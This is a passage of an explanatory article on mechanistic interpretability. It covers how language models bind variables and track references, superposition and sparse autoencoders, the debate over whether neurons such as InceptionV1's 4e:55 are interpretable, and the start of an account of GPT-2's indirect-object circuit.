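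The network learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it began giving the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often works because long chains of assignments tend to start near the top. Much later, accuracy rose again, eventually to more than 99.9%.

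Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find out how the final network does it. They ran the network a second time with a different number at the start of the chain, say 7 instead of 1, and copied activations from that run into the original, one position and layer at a time. Wherever this made the network output 7, the copied activations must have carried the value.

With the three lines above placed at the end of a longer program, the value takes roughly this path:

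| Position in the text | Layers where patching changes the answer |
|---|---|
| The 1 in `a = 1` | Up to about 6 |
| The `a` in `b = a` | About 7 and 8 |
| The `b` in the query | About 10 |
| The end of the query | After 11 |

Attention heads move the value at each step. One head, in layer 8, handles both the second and the third step of longer chains, much as a program can reuse an instruction. The network was also accurate on chains of up to 13 assignments, as long as the answer wasn't on one of the first two lines.

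Wu and colleagues also separated variable names from their values in the activations. At the end of an assignment, 10 directions carry the number and 26 carry the name of the variable that receives it. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the expected effect on the answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. So if `a` is 1, the activations at the end of `b = a` hold something like the record "b, 1".

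The network would probably process the three-line program differently if it were the whole input, because the answer is on the first line. For first-line answers, the trained network usually still uses the shortcut from the second phase and copies the number straight to the end of the query in layer 1. Training added the general method without removing the shortcut. The shortcut depends on program length, and accuracy on first-line answers falls sharply in programs of fewer than 14 lines. Somebody who tested only these three lines could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network can't follow variables.

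### Binding identifiers

Language models solve a similar problem when they read that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to keep Bob together with Thailand and apart from France. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it adds matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the activations:

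- Alice + first tag, France + first tag
- Bob + second tag, Thailand + second tag

Each person-country pair has a tag, which is a vector with one version for the person and another for the country. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

If this is right, one can move a tag without moving the word it marks. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 examples. Adding this difference to France's activations and subtracting it from Thailand's should swap the countries' tags, so that the model pairs Alice with Thailand. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b, a model from Meta, still gave the original answer.

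| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is especially persuasive because two edits that each ruin the answers cancel out when combined, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

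Tags from one task also work in others. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts about three people and their countries with tags from texts about coloured shapes. The model then got 71% right, compared with 88% with tags from the original task and 31% with random ones. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but in one question-answering task a model used a different mechanism.

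### Storing a value or its address

In software, a variable can hold a value or a pointer, which is the address of a value. After `b = a`, a program might have a second copy of the number 1 or only a pointer to the first. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks may also store information by reference, using either something like a pointer to a position in the text or a shared identifier, as databases do. Binding IDs are their main example of a shared identifier.

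In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of a model fetching a value by reference. They gave Llama-3-70B short stories and asked it what a character believes. In one example, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", where they serve as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks reach the end of the prompt and serve as a pointer. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the mark "second drink". A second lookup uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each lookup a lookback.

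They tested the second lookup with another story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The answer to the same question is now tea, the first drink. They copied the activations at the end of this prompt into the run on the original story:

- When they copied a layer after layer 56, the model answered "tea". The word itself had already arrived, so the copy carried it over.
- When they copied a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". The copy carried only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

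Beer isn't the right answer to either story, and the second story doesn't mention it, so the result is very hard to explain unless those layers hold a reference. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model. However, they ran the experiments on 80 short stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) used similar pairs of prompts to separate finding the right tag from fetching the word. It found that fetching the word was much less localised than finding the tag, and was spread over attention heads in several layers.

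### How probes mislead

References make probes harder to interpret. A probe for the word "coffee" in the layer 40 activations at the end of the prompt might find nothing, even though the information there determines the answer. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that identifiers could also be effectively random, as long as those in a given text differ enough from one another. A probe would then have no fixed pattern to learn.

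They also describe how a probe might find a real copy of a value even though that copy has little effect on the model's output. Suppose a layer stores, at every word, a transformed copy of the previous word's activations, and a researcher trains a probe to detect toxic language at the last word of each text. The last word is often harmless, so the probe may learn to read the copy. Deleting the copy might barely change what the model writes next, because the model relies more on the current word's activations. The best direction for predicting a behaviour may therefore differ from the best direction for changing it. Their example is hypothetical, but they cite several studies that found such differences.

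The same caution applies to attention. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined small language models that complete texts like "Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Oslo. Ann lives in". One of them, OLMoE, depended on heads that attend to the previous word, and ablating those heads reduced accuracy by 37.6 percentage points. Searching for the responsible heads by looking for ones that attend to the right city picked the wrong heads in this model.

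Interventions are better evidence, especially when the edit leads to a specific new answer, such as "beer" or a different set of legal moves. An edit that only makes the model fail could have damaged almost anything.

### Addresses that blur

An address in computer memory picks out exactly one place, but a network's references are vectors, which can match partially. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two binding IDs close together, the model's accuracy fell to about 50%, as if it were guessing between the two pairs.

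Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found a similar problem in long lists. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. They then copied in activations from the end of another text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. The copied reference could work in three ways, and each predicts a different answer:

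| What the reference specifies | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| The pair with Ann in it | ale |
| The word "pie" itself | pie |

The models used all three. In lists of 20 pairs, position worked well at the beginning and end, but in the middle it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were items near the right position, so position still gave an approximate location. The models compensated by relying more on the other two kinds of reference. A formula that combined all three had 95% agreement with the models' predicted probabilities. This process is more like a search that ranks every record by how well it matches several clues than like reading a memory address.

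### Values that stay put

A value in memory stays there until something changes it. Activations at an earlier word also remain available while the model processes later words, but not to every layer. An attention head in layer 8 can use the inputs to layer 8 at earlier positions, but nothing computed at those positions in later layers.

An interpreter also keeps a complete table of variables as it runs. Wu and colleagues looked for such a table by training linear probes at the end of each line. In the best layer, the probes got only 31% of the assigned variables right, and they got the complete table right 9% of the time. They concluded that the network tracks only what it needs for the answer. This fits their patching results, but the probes' failure is weak evidence by itself, because linear probes had also failed to find the board in Othello-GPT until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels.

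Information in these models flows only forwards, so later words in a text can't change the activations at an earlier word. A model therefore can't overwrite a value where it first appeared. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied what happens instead. Their texts describe a rabbit in box R and a sock in box S, followed by an instruction to swap the contents and a question about what is in box R.

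Oh and Demberg found that the model applies the swap when it reaches the question, rather than updating the contents of both boxes when it reads the swap. It goes from box R to box S and then fetches "sock" from where the word first appeared. Some databases work similarly, keeping a log of changes and working out the current value on request. In Gemma2-9B, a model from Google, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. The mechanism also appeared in three other models, with up to 12 billion parameters, though the Llama models carried the binding information somewhat differently.

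### One value, several uses

Once a program has stored a value, any instruction can read it, whether to print it, compare it or add to it. There is good evidence that networks also reuse some stored values. Changing the stored value of one disc in Othello-GPT changes its predictions for several moves at once, and binding IDs work across tasks.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give a further example in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. Using texts in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, they identified a few directions in the activations that control which colour a model gives. Directions trained on one kind of context, such as a character's belief, also controlled the answer in other kinds, such as a hypothetical or the past. This held in three models with about 3 billion parameters each.

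In another experiment, an object's colour also determined who should receive it. Steele and colleagues could ask the model to name the colour or to apply the rule, and they found that separate directions controlled the two answers. In an ordinary program, both operations would read the same variable, so changing the colour would change both answers. Compilers can cause a similar problem when they keep one copy of a variable in memory and another in a register, because changing the first doesn't update the second. If a researcher edits a model's activations and it then names a different colour, its later reasoning may still use the old one.

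## The cat-and-car neuron: whether neurons are variables

The researchers who found board squares, colours and variable names in activations had chosen the tasks themselves, so they knew what to look for. Someone who wants to find everything a network keeps track of has no list to start from. The simplest approach is to go through the neurons one by one and write down what each responds to, much as an engineer labels the variables in a decompiled program. Many researchers concluded that this wouldn't work, partly because of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. In October 2026, one of the people who had made that neuron famous announced that he and his colleagues had misread it.

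### Neuron 4e:55

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google released in 2014, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Many of its neurons are easy to label. Some detect curves, each at its own orientation, and *Zoom In* gives seven kinds of evidence for this. Images that researchers generated to excite such a neuron as strongly as possible contained curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. Artificial curves also excited it. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the one for the next orientation became active. The weights leading into the neuron implement a sensible method for detecting a curve, and later neurons use its output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set weights by hand to implement the same method, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

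Neuron 4e:55, in one of the later layers, is harder to label because it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite it contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors concluded that the neuron was not responding to a subtle feature that cats and cars share, and they called neurons like this polysemantic.

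Such neurons are a problem for the comparison with variables. Suppose a later neuron detects sports cars and has a large positive weight from 4e:55. The weight makes sense for cars, but a cat will also raise the sports-car neuron's activation unless other neurons that respond to cats lower it. Nobody can tell what the weight does without looking at many others. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Compilers also let several variables share a register, but at any point in the program the code determines which one it holds. When 4e:55 is active, the next layer can't distinguish a cat from a car by that neuron's value alone.

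### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network's features outnumber its neurons and have to share them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen.

If two directions in activation space are orthogonal (at right angles), a network can store a value along one without changing what it reads along the other. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 mutually orthogonal directions, but for vastly more that are nearly orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in that space is typically about 0.03 in size, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. So a value of 1 along one direction looks like a value of about 0.03 along another, an unwanted effect called interference.

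Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list of activations h, and then to recover the original list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b is a list of constants. Training minimised the sum of I_i (x_i − x′_i)² over all features and examples, where I_i is the importance of feature i. In the training data, each feature was 0 with probability S and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1.

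With five features and two activations, the outcome depended on how sparse the features were, meaning how rarely they were present. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. If each direction has length 1, the features produce these activations:

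| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| First activation | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second activation | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Anyone who studied only the first activation would call it polysemantic, because it is positive for features 1, 2 and 5.

To read a feature back, the network measures how far h points in that feature's direction, adds a constant and applies ReLU. With a constant of −0.31, this works for one feature and fails for two:

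| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 present: reading | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Only 1 present: output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 present: reading | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 present: output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the constant cancels the small positive readings and ReLU removes the negative ones. The correct feature comes out at 0.69 instead of 1, which the network can fix by making the directions longer. In the second case, the output contains feature 2, which is absent from the input, and neither of the two features that are present.

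Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is present half the time, two or more are present in 81% of inputs. If each is present 1% of the time, this happens in only about 0.1% of inputs, so the network loses little by sometimes getting those wrong. Networks without the ReLU never stored extra features in these experiments, however rare the features were, because they had no way to filter out the interference.

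Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. The larger network would have the tidy variables that Olah hoped for. But they also wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, features can be orthogonal to one another without lining up with neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds equally to both features, but there are no more features than neurons, and the features don't interfere with each other.

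### Recovering the directions

If superposition is the reason that neurons look muddled, the network still has variables, but they are directions that nobody has a list of. Researchers try to find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It approximates a vector of activations x by combining directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m.

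Each d is a direction, and each z says how strongly that direction is present. The autoencoder calculates the z's from x, usually with one layer of ReLU neurons or something similar. Training minimises

(size of the error)² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m),

so the autoencoder has to be accurate while using as little of the dictionary as possible.

In the pentagon, the activations (1, 0) could mean feature 1 at strength 1, or features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty favours the correct answer. But features 1 and 3 at strength 1 each produce the same activations as feature 2 at strength 0.62, so when features 1 and 3 are the active ones, the penalty favours the wrong answer. No method could distinguish these two cases using only the activations, so autoencoders also depend on such coincidences being rare.

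*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) recounts the method's early successes. Researchers working on small transformers found directions for DNA sequences, legal terminology and the like. Others then scaled the method up to models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. A related tool, the transcoder, imitates the calculation an MLP performs instead of reconstructing its activations.

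An autoencoder never reproduces the activations perfectly, and whatever it misses may matter to the network. Even a fairly accurate copy can be built from the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions by combining 3,200 known directions, about 20 at a time. They used some directions much more often than others, as seems to happen in real models, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on the resulting activations. All four accounted for 71% of the variation, but three found only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which limits how many directions can be active for each input, found 43%.

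When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. A similar method, BatchTopK, found only 3 of 3,200 but still accounted for about 67% of the variation. A researcher studying a real network would see the 67% but would have no list of true directions to check the result against.

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models and held parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily a language model could describe their features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using the features to make targeted edits. One of the restrictions still let the autoencoder learn a good deal. It allowed each direction to move until its cosine with the random starting direction was 0.8, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions such a direction can have a cosine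 of 0.6 with some feature of the network. Still, ordinary autoencoders learned more, and their scores on these tests were little or no higher.

An autoencoder's random starting weights also affect which features it finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in those weights. Some features appear in both dictionaries and others in only one. Many of the features found in only one are also easy to interpret, so a single dictionary probably misses a number of plausible variables. The researcher also has to choose the dictionary's size, often between 16 and 64 times the number of dimensions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, suspect that larger dictionaries contain more specific features. One dictionary might have a direction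 for cars where a larger one has separate directions for taxis and vans, and the method gives no way to tell which of these are the network's own variables.

Heap and colleagues also trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, after replacing the models' learned weights with random numbers. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature, then judged whether the words marked in other texts matched it. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

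A random network still processes each word consistently, so an autoencoder can find a direction that means "the word *bank*", which is easy to describe. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, the features became less tied to single words in later layers, so the autoencoders had picked up some effects of training that the score didn't measure. The score did separate trained networks from random ones in the smallest models.

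Given these problems, some researchers went back to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a model's computation took no more neurons than autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. When the model was given a city and had to name its state's capital, small groups of neurons handled single steps, such as going from the city to the state. Adjusting these neurons changed the answer.

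Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, still regard polysemantic neurons as widespread. They split each neuron's activity into several distinct meanings, and the resulting descriptions matched the neuron's activations better than descriptions written in a single pass. Both findings can be right, because a task may need only a few neurons even if each has other meanings that don't come up in that task.

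### The V shape

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had always been the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to the interpretability company Goodfire, went back to the images for 4e:55, which he had seen hundreds of times. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes a passage in which he describes asking himself for a few seconds what one thing they might show. His answer was a V shape, since a cat's face narrows towards the chin and the front of a car forms a V when seen from an angle.

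The V shape also fits the neuron's responses to images without cats or cars. V-shaped flames and fox faces excite the neuron and round shapes inhibit it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corners of pool tables and the noses of bullet trains. A Dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not excite it. These responses are better evidence for the V shape than relabelling the cat and car photographs would be, because the label "cats and cars" would not lead us to expect a response to a pool table.

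The evidence that the neuron detects a V shape isn't yet as good as the evidence for curve detectors. A V describes cats and cars more obviously than it describes furry legs, the third item on the original list. Cammarata also revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. So it is still unclear whether the neuron responds to any V or only to a V on certain objects. Researchers could find out by showing the network plain drawings of V's at various angles, and cats and cars with the V altered, much as the curve researchers did with artificial curves.

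According to Cammarata, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose or shape shared by cars, dogs and other objects. People had overlooked them because they described neurons with nouns. Someone who only has the words "cat" and "car" will need both to describe a shape that cats and cars share.

### A car among the dog neurons

*Zoom In* also gave as evidence for superposition a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its output over several dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Olah in 2019, says it was the only one they showed and the only one he ever saw. They had assumed that later neurons would recover the car from the combination of dog neurons, as the toy network recovers feature 1 from two activations. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination.

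This is a serious objection, because a stored value is useful only if something can retrieve it. If nothing does, a car's effect on the dog neurons may be ordinary generalisation, for example from the shape of a car to the similar shape of a dog. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition requires. The objection removes the best-known example of superposition in a trained image model, but Elhage and colleagues' networks still show that training can produce superposition.

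Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and branches out to related ones during training. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

Other neurons look polysemantic because the researcher hasn't understood the input. Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to "pr", to long strings of seemingly random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found words with "pr" in both.

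The two explanations predict different changes as a network gets smaller. Under superposition, a smaller network should put more unrelated things into the same neurons. Under recursive generalisation, it should use broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and saw broader categories in the smaller ones.

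He also retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers were still hard to interpret, but even the least interpretable neurons he followed were coming to respond to neighbouring concepts as well.

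This is good evidence that InceptionV1 didn't need polysemantic neurons to represent all its features. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than 1,000 categories of photograph and so are more likely to need polysemantic neurons.

### Nine poles in ten

Earlier attempts to label the neurons of language models had gone badly. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba, he tentatively estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

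The estimate counts poles rather than whole neurons because neurons in models like Qwen3 can have strongly positive or strongly negative outputs. Each neuron calculates two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth variant of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. If a neuron were positive for legal documents and negative for recipes, each pole would respond to only one kind of text, but someone who counted whole neurons might call it polysemantic.

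Thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, since the model, the tools and the criterion all changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a better comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, took a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. Sampling error could shift that figure by about four percentage points either way. Most of the improvement therefore came from how he examined and judged the neurons rather than from newer models.

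The criterion for "one job" therefore matters. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and had worked out the modular addition network, finds the criterion too loose and thinks several of Cammarata's examples are still polysemantic. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on how strict the criterion is. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks why these things share a neuron matters more than whether they count as one job.

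Whether the neuron is comparable to a variable depends mostly on how the rest of the network uses it. If later neurons treat "diy" and "do it yourself" alike, one variable for both is reasonable, and a programmer might write the same thing. If some later neuron should respond to only one of them, it needs input from other neurons to tell them apart, and the label "do-it-yourself" no longer explains what the connection does.

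### Sorting activations by their use

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study this kind of use in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November as a companion to Cammarata's essay. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons made it active and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had just one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, and the others had only a few. They say that some neurons are polysemantic, so they claim less than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

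Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So on any one token most neurons contribute little, and a reader can start with the few that contribute a lot. The result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because the researchers selected the weakest activations afresh each time.

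But a small rise in average loss can hide a large effect on rare inputs. If a neuron's weak activations matter in only one sentence in 10,000, removing them will hardly change the average.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in ordinary language, after running experiments on them. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
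- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations word by word. Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron, put the simulated values in its place, and recovered 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have repaired.
- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% comes from the easiest of these tests. If a neuron responds only to rivers in Colorado, the description "Colorado" would still score very well, because random text rarely mentions Colorado. Including passages about Colorado cities would make the test harder. The test can also miss a second meaning. If 5% of a neuron's firings were about tornadoes and the rest about Colorado, a description that left out tornadoes would lose only 2.5 percentage points in a test where half the passages make the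 neuron fire.

The 73% is more informative, because a description has to give the right activation strength at the right word to reverse the increase in loss. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best replacement could undo 8 of them, the description would undo about 5.8 of those 8. The other 2.2 come from something the neuron does that the description omits. The figure applies to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found were the most influential and the easiest to describe.

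testingthewaters (2026) objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that all these results also depend on the texts the researchers used, and suggests trying gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A variable's name stays correct when the program receives strange input, so these are good tests of whether a neuron's label does too. They also matter in practice, because people want to understand models partly to anticipate behaviour they haven't yet seen.

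### A smaller share of a larger number

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the measurement of weak activations to 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss each time and asked how many neurons a model had to keep on each token. In the four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold.

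| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The study also qualifies the 92.2% figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If its neurons are counted, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% limit.

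The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sent only texts about geography to one expert, that expert's neurons would appear to respond only to geography, whatever their weights were. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai didn't run this test on the model that Goodfire used, where the router's choice depends less on which token it receives.

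The study counted neurons but did not label them, so its results are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job. The count does show how much reading would remain even if every neuron had a perfect label. An engineer stepping through a program sees only a few variables change with each instruction. Someone following the largest Gemma 3 model through a single token has 286,000 neurons to consider, and would still need to know how they affect one another.

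This may explain why experts looking at the same results can sound so far apart. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That could be roughly true even if most neurons had clear labels, because a list of variables doesn't show what the program does with them. Chris Potts of Stanford, who has argued elsewhere that networks should be comparatively easy to understand, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems easier. Tigges and colleagues have since published measurements that answer his first complaint better than his second.

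### What would settle it

Nanda's other objection is that describing part of what a neuron does is much easier than guaranteeing that nothing is missing. Hindustan Times reports a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. In the pentagon, too, the meaning of one activation depends on another. The first activation is positive for three features, and the second is needed to tell which of them is present. If later neurons in a language model respond to combinations like this, a correct label for each neuron would still miss some of the network's variables.

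To show that neurons are variables, Cammarata and Tigges would therefore need labels that hold for weak activations and unusual texts, and that distinguish a neuron's real subject from closely related ones. They would also need to show that later neurons use the labelled meaning, most convincingly by changing a neuron and correctly predicting a specific new answer, as Prakash and colleagues did when they got a model to answer "beer". Finally, they would need to show that combinations of neurons carry little information that the separate labels leave out.

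Defenders of superposition need to find a circuit in a trained network where later neurons retrieve a feature from a combination of neurons that mainly represent other things. They could also retrain a network from different random starting weights. If it packs features together arbitrarily, cats should share a neuron with cars in one version and with something else in another. If cats and cars kept sharing a neuron, the most likely explanation would be that they have something in common. Sparse autoencoders would have to predict the effects of changes to the network better than neurons do, and clearly better than autoencoders with random parts.

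Even if every neuron had a good label, some variables would remain to be found. The board in Othello-GPT and the binding IDs in language models are directions in the residual stream, not neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation, so neuron labels would explain only part of what the stream contains. The rest comes from the original tokens and from attention heads, which have no neurons.

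## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: whether circuits are subroutines

A neuron's label describes what one part of a model responds to, but not how the parts work together. Circuits are the nearest equivalent that researchers have found in language models to a program's subroutines, which are pieces of code that each do one job and that other code can call. The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, and it supplies the missing name in texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how the model arrives at "Mary", the indirect object.

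### From the second "John" to "Mary"

A person could find the answer by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice, and giving the one that is left. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues found 26 that together do roughly this. They sorted them into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Job in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
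| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Look back from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the final "to" and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for the subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the final "to" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
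| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Induction heads would normally help the model predict "went" after the second "John", but in this circuit their output mainly signals that "John" is a repeat and shows where it first appeared. Nobody is sure what the negative name movers are for. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads make the model less confident, so that its mistakes add less to the training loss.

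"Interpretability in the Wild" measured the model's performance by the gap between its scores for the two names. The gap averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a selective form of activation patching. In ordinary patching, a changed head can affect the output directly or through any later head, and the result doesn't show which. In path patching, the researcher takes one head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and inserts that output into the original run. The researcher holds the other heads at their original values, so the change can reach only one chosen destination.

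Patching the paths from three heads, called name movers, to the final scores sharply narrowed the gap between the two names' scores. Patching paths into the name movers then identified the four S-inhibition heads, and patching paths into those identified the heads that detect the second "John".

Other experiments tested what each class of heads does. If the name movers copy names, their weights should turn a name's vector into a high score for that name. The correct name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

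The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John" or its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. The resulting gap was roughly

2.31p + 0.99t,

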